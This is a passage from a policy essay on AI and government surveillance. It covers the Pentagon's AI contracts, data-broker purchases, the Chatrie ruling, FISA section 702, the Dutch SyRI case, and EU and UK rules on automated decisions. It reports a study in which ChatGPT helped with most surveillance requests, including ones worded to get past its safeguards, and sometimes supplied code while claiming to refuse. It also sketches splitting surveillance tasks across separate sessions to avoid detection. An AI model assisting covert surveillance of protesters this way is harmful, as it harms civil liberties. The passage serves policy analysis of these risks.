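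A term in a usage policy does not change what a model can do, so a supplier that wants its limits to work must train the model to refuse. The Washington ruling makes this harder, because the majority allowed the Pentagon to treat such training as a security risk. OpenAI can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the system, which seems to give it more influence over a deployed model than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon has not objected, but OpenAI's position may be secure only as long as the two agree.

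### Surveillance work in ordinary pieces

A model that refuses could replace some of the restraint that reluctant officials once provided, but only if it recognises what it is helping to do. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested how the public version of ChatGPT responded to 110 requests for help with surveillance. The requests covered seven areas, including camera networks, monitoring software, profiles of individuals and automated tracking of activists. Half were in plain language, and the other half used wording designed to get around the model's safeguards.

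ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests, or 60%. When Hussain repeated the 22 unsuccessful requests with a short added instruction, 8 more succeeded. ChatGPT also helped with 40 of the 55 disguised requests, and 35 of those 40 answers mentioned neither a legal or ethical concern nor a less intrusive alternative. In a few cases, ChatGPT said it was refusing but still supplied working code for a narrower version of the task. Counting refusals alone would therefore overstate how well the safeguards work.

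Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to find out what the model might produce, and ran most of them only once, so these figures do not measure how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance in general. One person judged the answers, although ratings from two AI models matched those judgements in 84.5% to 95.5% of cases. OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model the public site uses, so others cannot repeat the test exactly. Much of the advice is probably available elsewhere, and the study included no comparison with an ordinary web search.

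ChatGPT helped with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, such as facial recognition with social scoring. This was the highest rate of any category, and it is the result most relevant to the Pentagon's contracts. Hussain concludes that the model failed to recognise the added risk of combining capabilities that are harmless separately. But each request gave the model the whole combination in a single message, and at least one openly described a government suppressing protests. That the model still helped suggests weak safeguards more than a failure to recognise the combination.

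Work split between separate sessions would be harder to detect, and the study did not test this. An analyst could ask a model to match phone identifiers to home addresses, then open a new session and ask which phones were outside a courthouse one morning. In a third session, the model could summarise the social media posts of the people on the resulting list. Each task would be routine in an investigation of a foreign smuggling network. If the files contain only numbers and addresses, no single session would show that the people are American protesters.

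A more capable model would not solve this, because it could not infer the purpose of the work from the file. Records that link all of an analyst's sessions could reveal the pattern. OpenAI might be able to keep such records in its cloud, if the Pentagon allows it. Under Anthropic's arrangement, only the Pentagon and its contractors could have kept them.

### When another supplier accepts looser terms

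Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI's agreement on the day of the deadline showed how quickly one of them could step in. A company that refuses to assist with surveillance loses its contract, while the government can still use other companies' models. Anthropic told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Other suppliers will have noticed how much Anthropic could lose. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation, describing the potential loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

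Anthropic's refusal did, however, draw attention to purchased data, and OpenAI went back to the Pentagon within days to ask for better wording. OpenAI also opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. In TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown concedes that the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered". But this pressure depended on a very public argument, and most negotiations over classified work attract no attention.

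Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company should be writing these rules. Congress could instead require every federal AI contract to contain the same limit on analysing purchased data about Americans. No supplier could then win business by dropping the limit, and the Pentagon could no longer object that an unelected company was setting policy. Congress would also need to give an inspector with the right clearances access to the logs, because a uniform clause would be no easier to enforce on a classified network than Anthropic's was.

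## Requiring a warrant for data the government buys

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over purchased data because American agencies can often buy what they would need a judge's permission to demand. Police must get a warrant to demand a technology company's record of where someone's phone has been. But if a data broker, a company that collects and resells personal data, has a similar record, an agency can buy it without a warrant. Civil liberties groups want Congress to require a warrant for these purchases too.

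### From a weather app to a government agency

One common way for location data to leave a phone is through an advertising company's code in an app. The maker of a weather app, for example, may include code that sends the company the phone's position whenever the app checks the forecast. The position comes with the phone's advertising ID, a string of characters that lets companies recognise the same phone in many apps without knowing whose it is.

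The second way is through an advertising auction. When somebody opens an app or web page with space for an advert, it sends an exchange a description of the device, the page and often the location. The exchange forwards this description to many possible advertisers, whose software bids within a fraction of a second. All of them receive the description, though only one wins the auction. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, accused the broker Mobilewalla of keeping location data from auctions it had lost. Browsing histories leak in the same way, because descriptions with the same ID can be combined into a list of what one person has been reading.

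Brokers merge these feeds and sell them, mostly to advertisers. KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026) reports that police departments and federal agencies, including the FBI, the Pentagon and ICE, also buy the data. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel declined to promise the bureau would stop buying Americans' location data, and said its purchases had produced "some valuable intelligence". His predecessor had indicated in 2023 that the FBI had backed away from location data derived from advertising.

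### Why removing names protects little

Brokers' location records typically carry no names. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this protects people, using 15 months of records from 1.5 million mobile phone customers. The records were crude by today's standards, giving only the hour and the nearest antenna each time someone used the phone. The researchers picked a few of these time-and-place points at random from one person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people, and two were enough for more than half.

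Rough arithmetic shows why so few points are enough. Suppose that 1 customer in 1,000 uses a certain antenna in a certain hour. About 1,500 of the 1.5 million customers match that point. If a second point were independent of the first, only one or two people would match both. Real movements overlap more, because neighbours often work in the same district, so singling someone out takes a few more points. Blurring the data gives little protection. The researchers found that uniqueness falls with roughly the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser leaves uniqueness at about 79% of its previous level.

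After singling out a record, an investigator still needs some outside knowledge of where the person was to name its owner, but seldom needs four random points. Bill Budington, a technologist at EFF, told KIOS that existing tools can show where a device is at night and during working hours. A home address and a workplace identify most people, and identifying them this way doesn't require a language model, unlike matching anonymous posts.

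Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) report in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that ICE has argued that buying location data raises no constitutional problem when the records are tied to advertising IDs instead of phone numbers. They call this claim spurious. It is hard to reconcile with the 2013 experiment, in which the records also had no names or phone numbers.

### The difference between demanding and buying

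The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police need a warrant to conduct a search in most criminal investigations. A judge may issue a warrant only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe the search specifically. These requirements apply only if what the police did counts as a "search".

In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people lose their constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. One case concerned cheques and deposit slips at a bank, and the other the numbers someone had dialled. This rule, the third-party doctrine, would cover almost everything on a modern phone if courts applied it literally. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply it to seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone used. It reasoned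 that these records reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers, and that people can avoid creating them only by giving up their phones.

*Carpenter* concerned records that police had ordered a phone company to hand over. Agencies that buy data say they don't force anyone to provide it. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. On this view, the government may buy from a willing seller whatever any company may buy.

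The statutes leave a similar gap. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 limits when phone and internet providers can voluntarily give customer records to the government, but it generally doesn't cover app developers and data brokers, which didn't exist when it was written.

The seller may be willing, but the people whose location data is for sale have usually not agreed to anything specific. The agencies' argument is therefore strongest for information that people knowingly publish, and weak for location histories that apps collect in the background.

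### What the Supreme Court decided in *Chatrie*

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose which phones were inside a given area at a given time. According to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google first supplied records without names for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Police selected nine of them and received two hours of their movements, inside and outside that radius. They then selected three, and Google gave police their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who later received a prison sentence of more than 11 years.

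The search also revealed a lot about people who had nothing to do with the robbery. Data from three of the nine phones showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Police first wanted further data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

The Court ruled by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. The government argued that two hours of location data reveals too little to count as a search, whereas *Carpenter* had involved a week. Justice Elena Kagan answered that a short extract is no real limit when officers can choose any two hours from a record of everybody's movements. They can choose the hours of a political rally, for instance. She also rejected the third-party argument, because people who use ordinary phone features are not sharing their location so that a company can look at it.

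The reasoning in *Chatrie* applies to bulk access more directly than that in *Carpenter*, where the harm came from how much the police had learned about one man. The harm in *Chatrie* came from the database, which let police start with a place and work back to names, much as Sacramento's police had started with electricity use.

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, which matters a great deal for bulk searches. Chatrie's lawyers compared the first step to the general warrants the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish, since Google had to search the records of millions of users to find 19. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have ruled the second and third steps unconstitutional because the warrant let officers pick the phones without returning to a judge. Laperruque and Ringrose describe several standards lower courts could adopt. A strict one would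 require probable cause to suspect everyone inside the fence, which would rule out most geofence warrants. A looser one, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested at the hearing, would require only that everyone inside was probably either a suspect or a witness.

The ruling's immediate effect may be modest. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and it was the only company known to comply with them. Since July 2025 it has stored users' location history on their devices, and it says it can therefore no longer answer such warrants. The ruling may not help Chatrie either, because courts can admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the police relied on it in good faith.

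In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito asked why phone locations should have protection when bank records do not, although card payments can show which doctors and political causes a person pays. The question is fair, and the majority did not clearly define which records are protected. Lower courts will have to decide whether the reasoning extends to web searches, number plate cameras and the questions people put to AI chatbots. The NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, a guide from the defence lawyers' association that represented Chatrie, already advises lawyers to challenge warrants that seek everyone who asked a chatbot about a certain topic.

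### Whether the ruling covers purchases

*Chatrie* did not address data brokers. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that its reasoning should apply to them too, because people whose torch or prayer app sells their location have shared it even less willingly than Google's users did. If that location is private when Google holds it, they argue, buying it should not make it public. The NACDL says only that the ruling could help to limit access through brokers.

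A court could easily rule the other way. The law firm ZwillGen describes the clear holding as a rule about compelling a company to produce data, and a purchase doesn't compel anyone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the sixth vote, reasoned differently. He treated the location history as Chatrie's personal property, partly because Google let Chatrie edit, export and delete it. People have hardly any such control over a broker's copy, so his theory might protect them less when the government buys their data, which is when they know least about what is happening.

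Somebody would also have to bring a case, but agencies keep their purchases secret, and people cannot challenge a purchase they don't know about. Litigation can also take years. The police obtained the *Chatrie* warrant in 2019, and the courts are still deciding whether it was valid.

### What the intelligence agencies' advisers found

In January 2022 a panel of senior advisers reported to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, on the agencies' use of commercially available information. The director's office published a partly redacted version of the report in June 2023. The panel found the data valuable for intelligence work. It also found that the data covers nearly everyone, and that agencies could once have obtained such data, if at all, only by targeting someone for a specific reason. One of its examples was using phone location or advertising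 records to identify everyone who attended a protest.

Intelligence agencies had traditionally treated anything for sale as publicly available, and so subject to light rules. The panel thought this made sense for telephone directories and newspapers but no longer suited the data that brokers sell. It also found that the agencies did not fully know what they were buying, and recommended that they catalogue their purchases, write common standards for them and protect the most sensitive data better.

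The panel was working for the agencies, so its account of the privacy risks is more persuasive than a campaign group's would be. But the panel did not propose a warrant requirement. In May 2024 the director's office issued a policy framework that asked agencies to identify sensitive datasets and add safeguards, but still let them buy the data. A later director can rewrite the framework without asking Congress.

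### What the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would do

The main proposal to close the gap is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The version the House of Representatives considered in 2024 would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from giving a third party "anything of value" for records from phone and internet providers, from people's online accounts, and from or about their devices. These records include location and browsing histories. The Act would protect Americans anywhere and anyone inside the United States. It would also stop other government agencies from passing such records to police or intelligence agencies, and keep records obtained in violation of the Act out of court.

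The Act's main exceptions are for information people have voluntarily made public, such as an open social media post, and for public government records. The Act also does not stop private companies from buying and selling the data among themselves.

The Act stops agencies from buying data and leaves them with the procedures they already use to demand it. Despite its name, it does not itself require a warrant for every record. Some records may need only a subpoena or a court order with a lower standard than probable cause. Phone location data now requires a warrant because of *Chatrie*. That ruling made the Act stronger than it was in 2024, when the law on short periods of location data was unsettled.

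The House passed the Act on 17 April 2024 by 219 votes to 199. The Senate never voted on it, so it expired with that Congress in January 2025. Montana enacted a similar rule for its own state and local authorities later that year.

### The fight over section 702

Supporters of the Act have tried to attach it to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which expires unless Congress renews it. Each renewal is a chance to add privacy rules. Section 702 lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the results for Americans' messages.

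The debate involves two separate warrant proposals. One would require the FBI to get a warrant before searching section 702 data for an American's messages. It failed in the House in April 2024 in a 212–212 tie. The other would ban the government from buying data without a warrant.

Both returned in 2026, with section 702 due to expire in April. In March, 133 organisations asked Congress to close what they call the data broker loophole before renewing the law (Common Dreams, *Rights and Tech Coalition Calls On Congress to End Warrantless Mass Surveillance*). They wanted agencies to need judicial approval before feeding purchased data into AI surveillance systems. The White House wanted a renewal with no changes. On 17 April Congress extended the section to the end of the month (Common Dreams, *Congress Must End Warrantless Spying Program*, 2026). Ruiz (2026), in *Congress Has One Chance to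 Require a Warrant*, criticised a late April proposal to renew it for three years, still with no warrant requirement. In June Guariglia (2026), in *The 702 Ultimatum*, complained that Congress had been postponing the expiry for months, with another deadline approaching.

The ban on buying data was still not law in July, when Laperruque and Ringrose urged Congress to pass it as a faster solution than litigation. *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2026), which the Brennan Center for Justice updated in October, describes reform of section 702 as overdue. In late 2026 federal agencies therefore appear to need a warrant to demand phone location data but not to buy it. Letting section 702 lapse would not change this, because agencies do not rely on it to buy data.

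The Act also has no separate rule for what an AI model may do with data agencies already hold; it controls only how they acquire data. The failed proposal on section 702 searches comes closer to such a rule, because it would have required a judge's approval to search records the government already holds. Congress could extend this to purchased data by requiring a warrant before an agency, or its AI agent, searches a bulk dataset for information about Americans. The requirement would also cover datasets that agencies bought before any ban took effect.

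### The agencies' objections

The Biden administration opposed the Act in 2024. It argued that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data, so Americans would gain no privacy and their own agencies would lose useful intelligence.

The premise is partly true, but a foreign buyer or a private company cannot arrest an American or cancel her benefits. The point about adversaries has also become weaker, because a week after the House vote Congress banned data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The ban is difficult to enforce because brokers resell to one another, but Congress plainly did not treat the existence of a market as a reason to allow the sales. The point about companies is stronger. As long as brokers can hold the data, someone may steal or misuse it, and a ban on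 government purchases would not prevent that. This is a reason to restrict the brokers too.

Police can get a warrant without a named suspect, which weakens another objection, that a warrant requirement would block investigators who use bulk data to find one. Police in *Chatrie* had no suspect but obtained a warrant because they could identify a crime, a place and a time. The Court also left room for searches without a warrant in emergencies. A warrant requirement would still stop agencies from searching the population's data for suspicious patterns when no crime has occurred, and supporters of the Act see that as its purpose.

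A warrant requirement would hinder intelligence agencies. An officer who wants to know which phones regularly visit both a foreign embassy and a weapons laboratory is not investigating a known crime, so no judge could issue an ordinary warrant. Agencies could still buy data about foreigners abroad, but a foreign spy in Washington would have the same protection as everybody else there. Congress could create a special court order for such searches, with strict limits on what happens to data from the other phones. Agencies would have less access than they do now by buying data, but how much less would depend heavily on the judges who reviewed the requests.

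### An agent that lists everyone at a protest

Suppose an official asks an AI agent to name everyone who attended a protest in a city square on a Saturday afternoon. Nobody committed a crime there. The agent would probably divide the work into these steps.

| Step | Under current law | If the Act passed |
|---|---|---|
| Demand from a technology company the phones that were in the square | Warrant | Warrant |
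| Buy the same information from a broker | No warrant, on the agencies' view | Forbidden |
| Follow those phones home in the broker's data | No warrant, on the agencies' view | Forbidden to buy |
| Match home addresses to names in public property records | No warrant | No warrant |
| Collect names from public posts and photographs | Generally no warrant | Generally no warrant |
| Merge the results into one list | No warrant | No warrant |

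The Act would block the two most important steps. A judge could not properly issue a warrant in their place, because there is no crime to investigate.

The list would be inaccurate and incomplete even without the Act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people attend and the broker has data on 5% of phones. The agent finds the phones of 500 protesters and 200 people who live or work nearby. If it matches 80% of the phones to the right person, 400 of its 700 names will be protesters, which is a precision of 57% and a recall of 4%. The list would be useless as a record of who attended, but it could still frighten people away from the next protest, including the 300 listed by mistake.

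If the agent could not use the broker's data, it would turn to public posts. These would give it fewer names, mostly of people who had chosen to be visible, although friends' photographs would expose some who had not. Facial recognition could add many more names. The Act does not regulate what police do with their own cameras, and Laperruque and Ringrose list facial recognition at protests among the questions that *Chatrie* leaves open.

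The answer changes if somebody breaks a shop window during the march, because police would then have a crime, a place and a time, and could ask for a geofence warrant. A warrant covering 20 metres around the window for five minutes might return a few dozen phones. Under the looser standard, officers could argue that everyone in the square was a possible witness and ask for the whole afternoon. If a judge agreed, the agent would get the list it originally sought.

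## European limits on profiling and automated decisions

The American proposals mostly control how an agency acquires data. European law also restricts what an agency does with data it already holds. An important test of those restrictions was SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court in The Hague stopped in February 2020. The judges relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds countries outside the European Union, including the United Kingdom.

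### What SyRI joined

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how Dutch law allowed municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax office, the immigration service and labour inspectors to pool 17 categories of data for the SyRI system, including data on work, fines, taxes, housing, pensions, debts and benefits. The judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that did not qualify.

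Dutch officials had tried something similar in a project that began in 2005. They used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities, much as Sacramento's police used electricity readings.

A SyRI project started when two or more agencies asked the social affairs minister for one. A separate foundation combined the agencies' files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and ran a risk model that gave points for each suspicious indicator. It then restored the names of everyone who scored above a threshold and sent their files to the labour inspectorate, where analysts decided whom to report as worth investigating. The reports stayed on a register for up to two years. Police and prosecutors could ask for them, but nobody had to tell the people concerned.

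The government disclosed only a few examples of indicators, such as having several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles within a short time. Rarer indicators received more points, but rarity alone is poor evidence of fraud. If 1 in 1,000 honest households and 1 in 1,000 fraudulent ones have several garages, having them is no sign of fraud. The judges could not tell whether officials had checked for this, because the government kept the model secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to it. They accepted that SyRI did not use self-learning software at the time, but could not verify the government's description of it as a simple decision tree.

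### Why the court stopped it

Article 8 of the Convention protects private life. A government may interfere with it only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is "necessary in a democratic society". To decide whether SyRI was necessary, the judges asked whether it met a pressing social need, whether the intrusion was proportionate to the benefit, and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

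The government easily showed a need. It put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute the figures. The judges agreed that the state should use new technology against fraud. They also held that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI was effective, although the claimants said its projects had achieved nothing. This is a weakness in the test, because a system that finds hardly any fraud cannot justify much intrusion. SyRI's precision should therefore have been central to the case.

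SyRI failed in court because nobody outside the government could check it. People could not defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the model worked. The judges also saw a risk that the model would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, especially since officials had used it only in what they called "problem districts". The analysts' review did not remove this risk, because how they made their final selection was also secret. Each agency judged only whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body assessed the combined data.

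Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had warned the court about the danger to the poorest people. He called the ruling a "clear victory", according to the American Society of International Law. The victory was limited, though, because the judges left in place the general power to exchange data to fight fraud and refused to order the government to publish its models or delete the data it had collected. A new system could probably survive the same test if an independent body approved each combination of data and could inspect the model.

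### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards.

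The word "solely" in Article 22 has long worried lawyers, as Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes. A company could calculate a score, pass it to someone else and argue that the recipient made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this after a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details and weights as trade secrets.

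The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, and held that calculating the score was therefore itself the decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

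The ruling applies when the recipient "draws strongly" on the score, and it could extend well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner compared AI systems with credit agencies, because both often prepare decisions that someone else formally makes. SyRI is a harder case. The Hague judges found that a risk report significantly affected the person, but they did not decide whether it broke Article 22. Some reports led to no investigation, so it would matter how often officials simply followed them.

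Governments can still authorise automated fraud detection, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud and tax evasion as reasons for doing so. But the CJEU held that the authorising law must include measures to correct errors and prevent discrimination, and must let people obtain human intervention and challenge the result. The law must also respect the GDPR's general principles, including purpose limitation.

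### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so the refusal made no sense to her. Austrian courts found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved in the check, then asked the CJEU what such information should include.

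According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of its ruling, a company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could make sense of it. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. For instance, the company could tell a customer that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months.

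Decisions made with a language model are difficult to explain. The model can write a convincing reason for any decision, but that reason may not describe what produced the result. An agency could test the reason by changing one fact in the file and running the model again. If the result also changes when the file stays the same, the decision was partly chance, which is a bigger problem for the agency than explaining it.

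The CJEU also ruled that if a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A similar procedure could have answered the Dutch government's worry about helping fraudsters, since the government could have shown SyRI's model to the judges without publishing it.

### What the AI Act bans

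The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for the technology itself. The GDPR continues to apply alongside it, as the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The AI Act regulates systems mainly by their use, although it has a separate computing threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still have applied to Robodebt's decisions.

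Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that are banned outright. Four of them concern surveillance.

| Banned practice | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| Social scoring that leads to disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated area of life | Scoring people for a specific purpose, using relevant data |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone | Helping a person assess a suspect on the basis of facts linked to a crime |
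| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security cameras | Databases from other sources, such as police photographs |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searches for certain victims, missing people and suspects in listed serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack |

For live face recognition, national law must also permit the exception, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, so police who are barred from identifying everyone at a protest as it happens might be able to search the recording the next day. The AI Act treats such searches as high-risk and requires them to relate to an offence.

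The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No well-known penalty has been issued under them so far. The best-known fines for scraping faces came under the GDPR, such as the €30.5 million fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on the American company Clearview AI in 2024. The lack of prominent cases under the bans might mean that companies have obeyed, or that regulators have made little effort to find violations.

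### High-risk duties and the 2026 delay

The AI Act allows many other sensitive uses but classes them as high-risk. They cover systems that public authorities use to assess, reduce or reclaim benefits, and many tools for policing and immigration. Developers must manage risks, test accuracy, document their systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Public authorities that use these systems must keep logs, assess the effect on fundamental rights and assign competent staff to oversee them. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation.

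Most of these duties have not taken effect. The EU postponed them in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the changes.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original Article 5 bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |
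| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including benefits and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley also gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the original AI Act, that date applied to systems already in use when the high-risk duties began. If it still does, an agency that installs a fraud detector before December 2027 could have until 2030 to comply, while one that installs it later would have to comply at once. That would reward agencies for installing systems early, which the rules should discourage.

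The Omnibus also makes it easier to check for the discrimination that worried the judges in The Hague. It lets developers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. An agency can hardly find out whether its model disadvantages immigrants if it isn't allowed to know who they are. Developers and users must keep the sensitive data secure and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

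Changes to the GDPR are moving more slowly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it. The Commission also proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the people it describes. Language models have made it much easier to identify people, so an organisation could well underestimate its own ability to do so. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the European Parliament and national governments were still negotiating these changes in late July 2026.

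### Where the protection runs out

The largest gap is national security. The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. The GDPR does not cover national security either, because the EU's treaties leave it to each member state. An intelligence agency could therefore build the kind of face database that the AI Act otherwise forbids.

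The national security exclusion has limits. If police use an intelligence agency's system for ordinary crime, the AI Act applies to that use. In a case that Privacy International brought, the CJEU held in 2020 that EU law applies when a government orders phone and internet companies to hand over customers' data in bulk, even for national security. The Convention also still protects private life, so someone could challenge a secret system on the grounds used against SyRI. But campaigners knew what to challenge in SyRI because the minister had to announce each project in the official gazette, and intelligence agencies make no such announcements.

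Ordinary police work falls under a separate EU directive, which also restricts fully automated decisions but lets national law authorise them. The limits on police systems therefore depend more on the quality of national law than on any single European rule.

Human review creates another gap, because Article 22 is easy to avoid if an official's click is enough to make a decision count as human. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by requiring the reviewer to have the competence and authority to change the result. But a competent official with 200 files to clear in a morning will still approve nearly all of them. The test in *OQ v Land Hessen* is better because it depends on what the recipient does with the score. If officials follow 98% of an agent's recommendations, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision, even if the officials formally have the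 final say.

That test could also wrongly flag good systems. If an agent is right 98% of the time, careful reviewers should agree with it about that often. To tell careful reviewers from nominal ones, an agency could slip deliberately wrong recommendations into their work and count how many they reject. If reviewers approve 90 out of 100 obvious planted errors, their review offers very little protection, even if the agent is usually right. The AI Act requires oversight by people who understand the tendency to trust a machine too much, but it does not require an experiment like this.

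### Looser rules in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the one on automated decisions. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically without needing consent, a contract or a specific law. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

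The new law defines a fully automated decision more clearly, as one with no "meaningful human involvement", but it lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful. A minister who wanted to automate benefits decisions could therefore help decide whether the officials approving each case were doing enough. The CJEU decided the SCHUFA case after Brexit, so British courts may consider its reasoning but do not have to follow it.

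The UK's intelligence agencies have their own data protection rules, which also limit fully automated decisions. But the rules allow any such decision that the law authorises, and a national security exemption can remove the limit. Privacy International found in November 2026 that the government keeps exempting the agencies even when it regulates AI, which leaves them using AI with "few guardrails or consequences". The group suspects that most other countries exempt their agencies too.

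The agencies also have money for new tools. In July 2025 the government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which invests in start-ups, another £330 million over four years for technology with both civilian and security uses. Privacy International thinks the technology may include AI. The funding is stronger evidence of ambition than of any particular surveillance programme, but without published rules the public has little other evidence.

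### One benefits-fraud agent under each rule

Suppose a benefits agency in an EU country builds an AI agent on a language model. The agent combines records from ten offices, reads recipients' social media posts, scores every recipient for fraud, writes to those with the highest scores, and stops payments to any of them who do not reply.

| What the agent does | Rule that applies | Likely result |
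|---|---|---|
| Joins the ten offices' records | Article 8 of the Convention and purpose limitation | Stopped, unless a law permits it with independent checks |
| Scrapes faces from social media in bulk to build a recognition database | AI Act ban on untargeted scraping | Stopped |
| Scores people on a spouse's nationality or unrelated posts | AI Act ban on social scoring | Probably stopped |
| Scores people on mismatched wages and benefit claims | High-risk duties, from December 2027 for new systems | Allowed |
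| Stops payments with no human review | Article 22 | Stopped, unless a law permits it with safeguards |
| Sends scores to an official who almost always agrees | Article 22, as the CJEU read it in the SCHUFA case | Probably the same as no human review |
| Gives no reason except the score | The right to an explanation | Unlawful |

The social scoring result follows European Commission guidelines from 2025, which give a very similar example of a welfare agency. The ban on predicting crime would probably not stop the agent, even though benefit fraud is often a crime, because a mismatch between wages and claims is a fact about the case and not just a profile of the person. A court might decide differently if the agent mostly used characteristics such as age and neighbourhood.

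A careful government could get most of what it wanted by passing a law authorising the agent, having an independent body approve the data, dropping the faces and irrelevant posts, and offering human review to anyone who asked. The agent could then lawfully stop payments on its own. As with Robodebt, this would still fail the people who never saw the letter, unless the law also required an official to establish the debt first.

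The same agent would face fewer obstacles in the UK. The agency would still need a lawful reason to combine the records, and the Convention would still apply. But it would not need a special law to automate decisions based on wages, and the AI Act's bans would not apply to a system that it built and used only in the UK. An intelligence agency in the UK or the EU could build nearly all of the agent without the AI Act applying.

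### The case that the rules cost too much

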